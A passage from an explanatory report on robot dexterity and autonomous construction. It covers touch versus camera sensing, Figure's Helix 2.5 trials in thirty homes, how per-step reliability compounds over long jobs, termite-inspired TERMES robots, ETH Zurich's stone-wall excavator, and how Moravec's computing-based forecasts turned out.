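Flexible materials are harder still. A wooden block can rest on any of six sides, but a towel can crumple in countless ways. According to Knowable Magazine, the dimensions of fabric change with every movement. The robot therefore has to look again after each pull. A cable sags and twists, so its plug may not point the same way as the robot's hand. Rivière and Denain mention a laboratory robot that inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed for connectors on flexible cables, but its robots do the same job over and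 over in a factory.

### Hands that need less control

A soft finger can make up for an error that a hard one would need a sensor and a program to correct. Suppose a metal finger and its arm give way by one millimetre for every 100 newtons. If the robot misjudges an object's width by half a millimetre, the force is wrong by 50 newtons. With a rubber pad that gives way by one millimetre per newton, the same mistake changes the force by only about half a newton. Similarly, a springy wrist that yields sideways lets a peg slide into a hole even when the arm has lined it up slightly wrong.

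In 2010 Eric Brown, Heinrich Jaeger and colleagues replaced a robot's fingers with a rubber bag of ground coffee. When the robot pressed the bag onto an object, the coffee flowed around it. A pump then sucked out air, locking the grains together. The researchers found that shrinking the bag's volume by less than 0.5 per cent was enough to grip objects reliably, with forces many times the objects' weight. The gripper had no touch sensors, and no program had to work out where to place fingers or how hard to press. But the bag can only grip objects it can press against and partly surround, and it can't turn a key in a lock.

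As well as preparing a robot's environment, people can change the objects in it to suit the robot's hand. Brooks describes how soft packaging and suction cups developed together, until suction became the easiest and fastest way to pick up soft parcels.

Brooks says the most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, a simple design from the mid-1960s with two fingers that move together and apart. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he thinks none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

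### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks wrote his essay when Figure and Tesla were planning to teach humanoids manual skills largely from video of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* proposed to collect such video on a huge scale in homes and workplaces, but the skill the company reported its robots learning from human video alone was navigating cluttered rooms. Brooks argues that no amount of video will teach a robot to use its hands well, because video doesn't record touch.

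Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling after engineers had put the data into a suitable form, whereas enthusiasts credit giving a network enormous amounts of data and letting it work out the rest. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks keep neighbouring points of a picture together, as the visual system does, and language models start from text that software has already split into words and parts of words. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch, storing it and playing it back.

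He then argues that people depend on touch far more than they realise. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

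Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Most learn to choose their next action directly from what they currently sense. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He calls the belief that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and he expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

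The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman still lit the match, and taking four times as long as a person is normal for a robot. She had also relied on feeling in her fingertips all her life, while a robot trained without touch would never have learned to depend on it. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, and many robots can do neither.

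Brooks also has a commercial interest. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers making them when humanoids are about to take over. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and several companies soon produced results that test it.

### Cameras as a substitute for touch

Brooks cited fifteen everyday tasks, such as turning a sock inside out or using a key, as examples of what robot hands could not do. His colleague Holson had set the tasks as challenges, choosing some because he thought they needed force sensing or hands with many fingers. Scientific American reports that a company completed eleven of the fifteen within months, using robots with simple grippers and no force sensors.

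The company was Physical Intelligence, and a camera close to the robot's fingers provided much of the information that touch would. When the robot grips something, the rubber on its fingers bends, and the camera shows how much. When it spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing. Robots do need some information about contact forces, as Brooks says, but they can get part of it without anything like skin. His claim that human-like touch is essential now looks too strong for tasks of this difficulty.

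These results provide little evidence about learning from video of people, however, because the robots learned from recordings of operators steering them through each task. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most tasks took under nine hours of these recordings. The results also depended on earlier training with data from many other robot tasks. A version of the model that had trained only on pictures and text before training on the recordings completed none of the tasks.

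The robot's gripper kept it from completing two of the hardest tasks, and no amount of training or computing would have changed that. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot could not turn the shirt the right way out. It also could not peel an orange without a tool.

Figure took the opposite approach and added touch. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that uses signals from touch sensors in the robot's fingertips and images from cameras in its palms. The robot could pick out individual pills, which the company says wasn't possible before. This fits Brooks's view that touch matters. But the hands gained both cameras and touch sensors, so the demonstration can't show which made the difference. Figure could find out by repeating the test with the touch signals switched off.

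### How often robots succeeded in early 2026

Rivière and Denain's review from February 2026 covers tasks that depend on touch and precision to very different degrees.

| Task | Attempts that succeeded | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items in warehouses | Above 99% | Close to human for Amazon's Vulcan arm | Thousands of types of object, in places designed around the robot |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% | About four times slower than an average worker | None shown to other types or sizes of package |
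| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About five times slower than a person on simple items such as towels | One model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower | No separate result |
| Holson's "Olympic" tasks | 52% on average | About five times slower when using a key | None shown to other locks or doors |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, some of whom put reliability as high as 99.9 per cent. The package figure comes from an uncut hour of video of a Figure robot. The last three rows are Physical Intelligence's measurements of its own robots. The company says it didn't do everything it could to raise the 52 per cent, and that its robots completed 72 per cent of the average task even though they often failed to finish.

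The difference between T-shirts and jeans shows how much the object matters, and its starting position matters too. A Google DeepMind robot that laced shoes succeeded 70 per cent of the time on the easy version of the task and 40 per cent when the laces were messy, although it had trained on 3,000 demonstrations of the messy version and only 2,000 of the easy one.

Robots can sometimes handle fabric reliably. A robot from DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. Over three months, another deployment folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundry customers, and 99 per cent met the quality standard. But napkins and towels from a commercial laundry are much alike, while a household robot has to handle whatever is in the laundry basket.

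Slowness is less of a problem than it might seem from the table. Warehouse robots can make up for it by working 20 hours a day, and most people wouldn't mind if a robot took all afternoon to fold the laundry while they were out, as long as it didn't often stop halfway.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had collected no training data. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) reproduces Figure's counts and rules. The robot attempted each of three chores 140 times. It got no credit for finishing only part of a chore, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

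| Chore | What counted as success | With human-behaviour data | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket, within three minutes each | 87 (62%) | 12 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket, within a minute each | 56 (40%) | 7 (5%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, and the duvet spread out | 94 (67%) | 16 (11%) |
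| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives 9 per cent for the model without the data, although its counts work out at 8.3.

The comparison is a good one because the two models had the same design, the same training on the chores and the same tests, but only Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of human behaviour. People contribute to Index through a phone app, according to Figure's *Introducing Index*, and Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports more than 90,000 contributors a week. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that none of the tested chores made up more than 1.9 per cent of the data, so the gain did not come from filling Index with recordings of those chores.

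A phone app presumably can't record how hard someone's fingers press, so the result counts against Brooks's view that recordings without touch are the wrong data. Human video had already roughly doubled a Physical Intelligence robot's performance on four tasks, and the gain here was much larger. But the chores were not a hard test of dexterity. In the passage Brooks quotes, Holson explains that folding towels needs little force or precision, because a robot can pinch, pull and see whether its grip is holding. The Helix robot also had its own touch sensors, which Fox says can detect a force of three grams. The test shows that recordings of people can help a robot do household chores in new places, but it is still unclear whether they could teach it to light a match.

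The homes and objects were unfamiliar to the model, but the chores were not, because Figure had trained a separate version for each chore on examples from other places. It bought the toys, towels and bedding for the test and checked that they had not appeared in those examples. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys or rumpled the bed without following a set arrangement. The homes may have been easier than average, though. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) says they still looked like thirty well-lit show flats.

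Rivals concentrated on the 183 failures. Tony Zhao, who runs the robot company Sunday, wrote that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, took the numbers as proof that robots trained by imitation don't generalise at all, arguing that a system that generalises should work everywhere, every time. His definition combines transfer with reliability, which are more useful to keep separate. Figure reports at least one success in every home, which is good evidence of transfer, but a robot that fails 44 per cent of the time is too unreliable for most owners.

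According to 爱范儿, Figure found that Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 homes as the previous model, Helix 02, did at a single site where it had trained. If so, unfamiliar surroundings probably don't explain most of Helix 2.5's many failures, and the chores themselves were still hard for the robot.

Figure designed and scored the test itself. Independent tests are scarce because someone has to buy the robots and reset the room after every trial. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, an attempt to share this work among volunteers, who compare pairs of robot models. Some teams signed up as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which the article treats as a way of gaming the results.

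Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports a much lower success rate. Stanford University's AI Index found that robots fail at about 88 per cent of household tasks. This doesn't contradict Figure's result, because Stanford's result came out five months earlier and Figure chose three chores and trained its robot for them. An average for household tasks also depends heavily on which tasks it includes.

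### Why long jobs fail

Most useful jobs consist of many steps. If each step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent and one failure ruins the job, then

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

A robot with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of a 20-step job has only a 36 per cent chance of finishing the job. With 99 per cent per step, the chance of finishing is 82 per cent, and with 99.9 per cent it is 98 per cent.

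The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate the success rate per toy from Figure's results. To put about 14 toys in a basket 40 per cent of the time, a robot needs to succeed with about 94 per cent of individual toys. The model without human-behaviour data needed about 81 per cent per toy to finish 5 per cent of the time. So the eightfold gain in tidy rooms corresponds to a much smaller gain in handling toys. The success rate per toy is a better measure of how much the robot's skill improved, though the rate of tidy rooms matters more to someone who wants a tidy room.

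Success rates per item also help to compare Figure's robot with Sunday's. humanoid.guide reports that Sunday's ACT-2 model folded 99.1 per cent of 785 garments in unfamiliar homes, by the company's own count. 极客公园 warns against comparing this with Figure's 62 per cent, because Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels. At 99.1 per cent per garment, Sunday's robot would fold four in a row about 96 per cent of the time. Figure's robot needed to succeed with only about 89 per cent of its towels to reach 62 per cent. Sunday's robot therefore seems considerably more reliable at folding, although Figure's also had to put each towel in a basket and beat a time limit.

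The steps in a real job seldom succeed or fail independently. A dim room or a slippery duvet makes every step harder, so failures tend to cluster. Suppose a robot succeeds at 98 per cent of steps in half of all homes and 92 per cent in the other half. Its average is still 95 per cent, but it would finish 43 per cent of 20-step jobs, compared with 36 per cent if its success rate were 95 per cent in every home, because more of its failures fall in the same homes.

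### Recovering from mistakes

The formula is too pessimistic for a robot that can correct its mistakes. Suppose a robot succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time, and can notice and undo every failure. If it retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 per cent. Its chance of finishing 20 steps then rises from 36 to 95 per cent, even though its first attempts are no more reliable.

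Some failures can't be undone, and the robot may not notice others. If these two kinds make up one failure in five, a single retry gets the robot through 79 per cent of the jobs, and unlimited retries would raise this only to 81 per cent. Beyond the first retry, avoiding breakages would help more than extra attempts. This partly explains why folding is easier to automate than cooking. A robot can shake out a badly folded towel and start again, but Rivière and Denain note that in cooking, timing can make errors unrecoverable.

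A second attempt also has to differ from the first. If the robot repeats a movement that failed because the object was slippery, it will probably fail again. If the second try has only a 50 per cent chance of success, and the robot notices and undoes every failure, it finishes 60 per cent of 20-step jobs. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which Helix 2.5 missed the last toy on the floor and then reached for it from another angle. The robot also stepped back and changed its stance when it was badly placed.

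Robots can learn to recover from errors by training on demonstrations in which people make and correct them. For its package-sorting robot, Figure removed slow and failed demonstrations from the training data but deliberately kept those in which the operator corrected an error, according to its *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*. If every demonstration went smoothly, the robot would have no examples of what to do after a bad grasp. Touch could also help, because a fingertip sensor can detect that an object is slipping while a firmer grip can still keep it from falling.

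In warehouses, people can step in when a robot fails. Amazon's Vulcan arm alerts a worker when it can't handle an item, so a rare failure takes a few minutes of the worker's time while the rest of the job continues. A robot in the thirty-day test would have no human help, and if it dropped a single part that it could not pick up again, it might end up without a shelter.

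## Building things

A builder has to find material, shape it, carry it, place it, check the result and repair what goes wrong. Robots can carry and place material well enough to build stone walls several metres high. They rarely find or shape it themselves, because people usually supply bricks or blocks made for the purpose. Few robots can undo a mistake.

Termites do all six. *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* (Petersen, 2014) describes African termites about a centimetre long that build mounds up to five metres tall. The table compares these termites with an excavator that researchers at ETH Zurich adapted to build walls from loose stones without mortar.

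| Step | Mound-building termites | ETH Zurich's excavator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding material | Dig soil in and around the nest | Uses laser scanners to pick out stones that people have spread on the ground |
| Shaping it | Moisten the soil and form it into soft pellets | None; it uses each stone as it is |
| Carrying it | One pellet at a time, in the jaws | One stone at a time, in a gripper that can handle three tonnes |
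| Placing it | Add the pellet to what other termites have built | Puts the stone where a planning program expects it to fit and stay up |
| Checking the result | Respond to whatever they come across while working | Scans the wall again after each stone |
| Repairing it | Plug a fist-sized hole within a couple of hours | Allows for a stone that has settled badly when planning the next; a person deals with falling stones |

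### How insects build without a foreman

Termites build without a leader. If one drops some soil, another carrying a load may add to it, so a pile attracts more soil as it grows and eventually becomes a pillar. Termites start more pillars about a body length away and later join the tops with an arched ceiling. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning that each builder responds to what is already built. The workers don't need to exchange messages or remember a plan, and any of them can carry on where another left off.

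Stigmergy can go wrong when a familiar cue appears in the wrong place. In the 1970s the biologist Andrew Smith studied an Australian mud wasp that builds a curved funnel over the hole leading to its nest. When he made a hole in the top of a finished funnel, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first instead of patching the hole as a human builder would. The damage apparently looked like a nest entrance to the wasp.

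A termite mound is more than pillars and funnels, and Petersen notes that biologists know very little about how a whole mound takes shape. Some researchers think the mound is mostly a by-product of termites carrying wet soil out of the nest during the rainy season.

Honeybee comb is easier to observe, but biologists still disagree about how bees build it. Bees line up new cells with the dents in unfinished comb, which helps to explain where a cell goes but not how it becomes a hexagon. In 2013 Bhushan Karihaloo and colleagues reported that new cells start out round. They argued that bees warm the wax until it flows, and that surface tension then pulls the walls straight where cells meet. But the same year, Daniel Bauer and Kaspar Bienefeld filmed bees working the wax into hexagons with their jaws and legs. They measured wax temperatures of 33.6 to 37.6°C, below the roughly 40°C at which they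 thought it would flow.

A bee needs much less skill if the wax flows, because it only has to make a rough tube, which then settles into its final shape. If the wax doesn't flow, the bee has to shape each wall accurately.

### The rules of TERMES

TERMES, a Harvard project, applied stigmergy to small climbing robots. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes the system, which, unlike termites, starts from a plan. A user specifies a structure made of square bricks, and a program works out one-way routes over it before building starts. Every route begins at the first brick, called the seed, and no step along it is more than one brick high, because the robots can't climb higher. If the program finds no suitable set of routes, it rejects the design.

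Each robot then fetches a brick, follows the edge of the structure until it finds the seed, climbs on and walks in the permitted direction. It adds its brick at the first site where all of these are true:

- The plan calls for another brick there.
- Every neighbouring site that leads into this one is already higher or finished.
- Every neighbouring site that comes after it is at the same height. (The robot ignores a neighbour if the finished structure will have a cliff between them.)

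The robot moves forward one site and puts the brick where it was just standing.

To illustrate the rules, suppose the plan is a small hump of three sites in a row, with heights of one, two and one, and the seed already occupies the first site.

1. The first robot climbs over the seed and down to the empty middle site. The seed is finished and the last site is also empty, so the robot moves on and places a brick in the middle.
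2. The second robot reaches the middle, which still needs a brick. But the last site is lower, and building here would leave a drop of two bricks. The robot walks on and places its brick at the last site as it leaves.
3. The third robot finds the middle and last sites at the same height, so it adds the second brick to the middle.

No robot needed information about what the others were doing. Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will complete any design the program accepts, provided the robots make no mistakes.

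### What the bricks do for the robots

A TERMES robot weighs about 800 grams and has only a few simple sensors, so its bricks are designed to compensate for its limitations. They are foam squares 21.5 centimetres wide, with markings that a robot can follow and count to keep track of its position. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) explains that magnets and matching shapes align each brick with its neighbours. The robots can therefore place bricks slightly inaccurately and still build a straight wall.

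The robots worked well in short demonstrations. Three of them built an eight-brick trident-shaped structure in 31 minutes without an error. But when Petersen had one robot build a three-brick staircase ten times, she had to step in about ten times over four hours because of problems such as a low battery, dusty sensors and a fall.

She reports that the robots placed about 10 per cent of bricks badly. If placements are independent, the chance of placing eight bricks in a row correctly is 43 per cent, and for fifty bricks it is about 0.5 per cent. The robots couldn't sense whether a brick had attached properly or remove one that hadn't.

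Petersen also warns that a broken robot stuck on the structure can block the route and stop all the work. The Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* reports that the others carry on if one breaks down or leaves, which is true if the broken robot is out of the way.

TERMES also needed a smooth, level, black floor and steady lighting. Every brick had to rest on the ground or another brick, so the robots couldn't build a roof. Petersen suggested bricks that unfold into roofs when a robot puts them down, but the difficult part would again have been built into the bricks.

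### Walls from irregular stones

ETH Zurich's excavator can't rely on uniform bricks. Its stones differ in shape and can weigh more than a tonne, so a small error in one changes how the next will fit. Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous dry stone*, therefore plan the wall one stone at a time:

1. The excavator picks up a stone and turns it in front of its laser scanners to record its shape.
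2. A program looks along the top edge of the unfinished wall for places where the recorded stones might fit. By comparing rough shapes, it cuts more than a million combinations to a few thousand.
3. It rejects positions that a stonemason would consider unstable and tests the best of the rest in a physics simulation.
4. The excavator places the chosen stone and scans it again. The program then plans the next one around where this stone actually came to rest.

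In its first large test, the machine built a wall three metres high and five metres long from 40 stones. The outer face was generally within 10 centimetres of the intended surface. That would be poor for a brick wall, but the stones weighed about 760 kilograms on average. When the plan required turning a stone over and the excavator couldn't grip it in the right way, a person had to flip it first.

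*A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials* (2023) describes two later, larger walls, one freestanding, 10 metres long and 4 metres high, and the other a permanent retaining wall in a park, 65.5 metres long and 6 metres high. According to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous excavator builds retaining wall*, the freestanding wall contained 109 boulders and pieces of concrete, and the excavator built it with nobody in the cab. It took 17.4 minutes per stone, or about 32 hours spread over two weeks. The wall stood on a concrete slab inside a building, so the excavator did not have to deal with mud or passers-by.

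The park wall contained 938 pieces, and building it took more human help. A person sat in the cab, drove the excavator between operations and dealt with surprises such as a falling stone, while the machine did the scanning, picking and placing. The excavator therefore handled individual stones autonomously, but not the whole job.

Equipment World's *Autonomous Excavator Builds Stone Retaining Wall (Video)* reports that the robot took 21 minutes per stone including the initial scan and 12.2 minutes without it, while a skilled operator averaged 11 minutes. The researchers point out that such an operator usually needs string or paint to mark the line of the wall, and often one or two people on the ground to fill gaps with small stones and soil. The robot may therefore already compare well in hours of human work.

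These walls are the best evidence here that robots can build with material that wasn't made for them. The doctoral thesis *Autonomous Dry Stone* (2023) reports that the stones included demolition rubble and boulders unearthed on construction sites. According to Vision Systems Design, the machine also dug up soil and dumped it nearby to form terraces beside the park wall. But a human crew still brought it stones and fuel.

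### Flying printers and climbing robots

Drones can build in places that an excavator can't reach, but they can carry very little. A team led by Mirko Kovac gave drones nozzles that deposit soft material in layers, as a 3D printer does, and used other drones to scan the work and check its shape. The drones printed a cylinder of insulating foam 2.05 metres high in 72 layers, but a cylinder of cement-like mixture reached only 18 centimetres, in 28 layers. A small moving arm under the printing drone corrected for its wobble and kept the nozzle accurate to about five millimetres.

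The drones worked under human supervision. Advanced Science News' *A swarm of flying 3D printers inspired by bees* reports that people refilled the material and recharged the batteries by hand. The scanning drones could detect a badly printed layer before the next one covered it, a step that TERMES lacked.

NASA took the opposite approach to ETH Zurich and made the building material as regular as possible. Its ARMADAS robots move like inchworms over a lattice of identical open blocks. In a laboratory test described by NASA, three of them built a shelter about the size of a shed. Two carried blocks along the outside, while the third worked inside the lattice and fastened the blocks together. Nanowerk's *Self-assembling robotic structures with mechanical metamaterials for autonomous construction (w/video)* reports that the robots used 256 blocks and navigated by counting their movements along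 the lattice, without complex computer vision. They first ran through the whole sequence in simulation, according to Construction Dive.

Christine Gregg, the project's chief engineer, describes NASA's construction robots in Construction Owners' *NASA tests autonomous construction robots* as "very simple and reliable robots that operate in an extremely structured lattice environment". Because the blocks set their own spacing, the finished structure can be more precise than the robots that built it. This could be very useful on the Moon, where NASA wants robots to build before people arrive, but someone has to make the blocks and send them there.

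None of these structures would have passed the thirty-day test, which requires a shelter that stays dry inside. TERMES can't build overhangs, the excavator's walls have no roof, and rain would fall through an open lattice unless someone covered it. A mason bee avoids the problem by moving into a hole that already has a roof. A robot on the plots would be allowed to do the same.

### Robots that add parts to themselves

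A robot that lives outdoors for a month may have to repair its own body as well as its shelter. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that grow by picking up parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The parts are bars called Truss Links, each with its own motors, battery and computer. A bar weighs 280 grams and stretches from 28 to 43 centimetres. Magnets at the ends let it join other bars at almost any angle.

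A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle, which can steer, and six can form a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base), which can topple itself over obstacles. In one experiment, a tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which let it move down a slope about two-thirds faster. In another, a tetrahedron dropped a bar whose battery was assumed to be dead for the test and replaced it with one it found nearby.

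The comparison with metabolism is generous. An animal breaks food down and makes new tissue from it, but these robots can use only finished modules that cost more than $200 each and have charged batteries. They also had very little autonomy, because a person controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard. Folding six bars into a tetrahedron took dozens of attempts, while the researchers adjusted the ramp and obstacles and the operator learned the controls. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars never formed a tetrahedron.

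Even so, replacing a whole module is a sensible way for a robot to repair itself. It takes much less skill than opening a broken motor, and a robot could carry a few spares. Better control programs would help. Wyder and colleagues plan to build a faster simulator to train them.

### Furniture and building sites

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated the assembly of an unfamiliar piece of IKEA furniture "early research stage", their lowest rating, even though furniture, unlike a stone wall, comes with its parts already cut and drilled. The closest demonstration they found was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that held shelf planks in position while a person put in all the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles so that the robot could grip it.

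The parts explain much of the difference. The excavator repeats one action with stones that can sit slightly askew, whereas assembling a shelf requires several kinds of part, a tool, and holes that line up to within about a millimetre. A wrongly fitted panel may also go unnoticed until a later one won't fit.

On building sites, mistakes can persist and add up in the same way. If a robot lays 40 courses of bricks and each comes out one millimetre too high, the wall ends up four centimetres too tall, and a window frame made elsewhere may not fit. If the errors are random, with a typical size of one millimetre, many cancel and the total is usually only about six millimetres. Measuring each course from a fixed point would keep both kinds of error from adding up. The excavator does the same by rescanning the wall after every stone.

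Sites also change from day to day. Scaffolding may block a doorway that was open yesterday, so a robot can't rely on an old map. Timber warps, and mortar sets faster in warm weather. Several trades depend on one another's work, so a robot that plasters a wall before the electrician has finished creates a costly problem, even if the plastering is perfect.

For these reasons, construction robots in commercial use mostly do one job each. Rivière and Denain list demolition, bricklaying and surveying as examples. A construction robot may also have little autonomy. Demolition robots are usually controlled remotely by a person, who makes the decisions while staying away from falling concrete. Autonomous machines are better suited to building solar farms than houses, because the same panel goes onto the same kind of frame thousands of times and few other trades are in the way.

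Rivière and Denain think that automating even single steps of construction would be major progress, since the industry's productivity has barely grown in decades. A contractor can buy a bricklaying machine and leave the other steps to people, whereas an animal that builds its own home has to be able to do every step.

### Where faster computers would help

Computing power helps most with planning. In the worst case, the time to find routes for a TERMES structure grows exponentially with the number of sites, so a faster computer could handle larger designs. But the computer has to find the routes only once, before building starts, and typical structures take far less time than the worst case. The robots themselves need very little computing.

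Planning was also a small part of the excavator's work. It took about a minute per stone on a laptop, so an infinitely fast computer would have saved about 40 minutes on the 40-stone wall. Extra computing power would be more useful for searching through more stones, since the program finds better matches when it has more to choose from.

Reducing scanning could save more time. On the park wall, scanning took nearly nine of the 21 minutes per stone, mainly because the excavator had to pick up each stone, turn it round and put it down again. A program that could predict the shape of a stone's hidden side from a quick scan might avoid some of this handling. But its predictions would sometimes be wrong, and moving a one-tonne stone that doesn't fit is slow.

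Repair depends more on how the parts join. Petersen built a prototype brick with magnets that a robot could switch off by touch to remove a misplaced brick. The electronics worked, but she didn't have time to program the robots to use them. NASA's blocks have fasteners that robots can undo, and a dry-stone wall comes apart because it has no mortar. All three designs allow mistakes to be corrected because their joints are reversible. A faster computer could help a TERMES robot work out which brick to remove, but it wouldn't release a brick held by ordinary magnets.

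Robots are furthest behind insects in shaping material. Bees make wax in their bodies, and a mason bee gathers mud that is soft enough to fill any gap and then dries hard. Material like this tolerates small errors that would leave a gap between two rigid blocks. Kovac's drones come closest, because their foam and cement also go on soft and then set, but people mixed the ingredients and filled the tanks. To work without that help, a drone would need tools to dig, wet and mix whatever soil it landed on, and it would have to be light enough to fly with them.

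## Forecasts based on computing power and how they turned out

A faster computer would do little for a robot that has to dig and mix its own mud. Moravec nevertheless used the growth of computing power to predict when robots would do people's chores, and later researchers used it to predict when AI would match people at intellectual work. Their argument has three premises:

1. A skill needs a certain amount of computing, which one can estimate from an animal's brain.
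2. Computers with that much power will be cheap by a certain date.
3. Suitable programs will follow soon after.

If all three premises hold, a graph of computer prices is enough to predict when robots will acquire a skill. The robotics record mainly tests the third premise, because computers improved on schedule but robots did not acquire the skills on time. A late skill could also mean that the estimate in the first premise was too low, in which case robots should acquire the skill once they have far more computing power than the estimate.

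### Moravec's four generations

Moravec expected robots to repeat the evolution of animals in four generations. Each would have a computer that matched a larger brain than the last, according to the retina comparison. He published one set of figures in 1999 and 2000 and revised them in *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003).

| Animal equivalent | Forecast of 1999–2000 | Forecast of 2003 | What the robots would do |
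|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS by 2010 | 10,000 MIPS by 2020 | Almost any simple chore, by following a program written for it |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | 300,000 MIPS by about 2033 | Adapt, and improve through success and failure on the job |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | 10 million MIPS by about 2043 | Learn quickly by imitation and by rehearsing in simulation |
| Human | 100 million MIPS by 2040 | 300 million MIPS by about 2053 | Reason abstractly and generalise |

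The first generation would be as big as people, and in 1999 he named vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish as typical chores. His third premise was partly a forecast about sales, because he didn't think a 5,000-MIPS computer would produce such a robot by itself. He expected a business to grow from navigation units for fork-lift trucks and floor scrubbers to home vacuum cleaners and then to cleaners with arms, with the income from each product paying for the next.

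In 2003 he also used the fossil record to support his timetable. He estimated that evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first animals with nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and that self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would need another 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of our ancestry. This assumes that engineering difficulty is proportional to evolutionary time. It also assumes that the robots of 2003 were as capable as guppies, which nobody had tested.

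Between the two forecasts, the predicted arrival of the first generation of robots slipped by ten years and that of the last by about thirteen. Slow computers can't explain the delays, because 1,000 MIPS, a speed only high-end desktop machines reached in 1999, was common in PCs by 2003.

### Scoring the dates that have passed

A hardware forecast counts as a hit if, by the end of the forecast year, people could buy a computer of the stated speed that the robot could carry. A behaviour forecast counts as a hit if, by then, people could buy a robot that did what Moravec described, needed no specialists to install it, and usually ran for six months between problems. Moravec considered the last two conditions essential for commercial success. A behaviour forecast counts as a partial hit if the robot did a substantial part of the job, or did all of it but less reliably.

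| Forecast | Due | Hardware | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots with 1,000 MIPS find their way reliably through unfamiliar places (1999) | 2009 | Hit | Partial hit |
| Person-sized robots with 5,000 MIPS do almost any simple chore (1999) | 2010 | Hit | Miss |
| Affordable vacuum cleaners learn their way around a home, and recharge and empty themselves at a dock (2003) | 2013 | Hit | Partial hit |
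| Person-sized robots with 10,000 MIPS do almost any simple chore (2003) | 2020 | Hit | Miss |

Computer hardware improved faster than forecast. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh desktop computers, for about six million dollars, and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations a second, or about 9 billion per computer. If one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction, an ordinary desktop computer had passed the lizard figure for 2010 six years early and nearly reached the figure for 2020.

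The two forecasts that partly came true are both about getting around. By 2009 robot vacuum cleaners were working in homes their makers had never seen, though the popular ones moved around without a map. By 2013 shops sold models that mapped the home and returned to a dock to charge, but owners generally still emptied them by hand, and even in 2026 household robot vacuums regularly needed rescuing. The two forecasts that failed are about chores in general, most of which need hands, and they would still be wrong today. In September 2026 Figure's robot completed only 56 per cent of its attempts at three chores it had trained for.

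Robots have since had far more computing power than Moravec thought those chores would take. The Jetson Thor T5000 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations a second, some 50,000 times the lizard figure and more than he expected robots to have in 2053. Even allowing for the difference between these operations and his instructions, a shortage of on-board computing could explain the failed forecasts only if his estimate of the computing required was too low by an enormous factor. The third premise is more likely to be wrong.

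Moravec's comparison with animal brains gave him the wrong order of abilities as well as the wrong dates. His later generations of robots aren't due yet, but some of their abilities have already arrived. Generalist's GEN-1 got faster through practice, which he expected from the mouse generation. Figure's robots learn by imitation, which he expected from the monkey generation, and language models do the abstract reasoning that he left until last. Yet there is still no robot that can do nearly every simple chore.

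### Robots did improve when computers did

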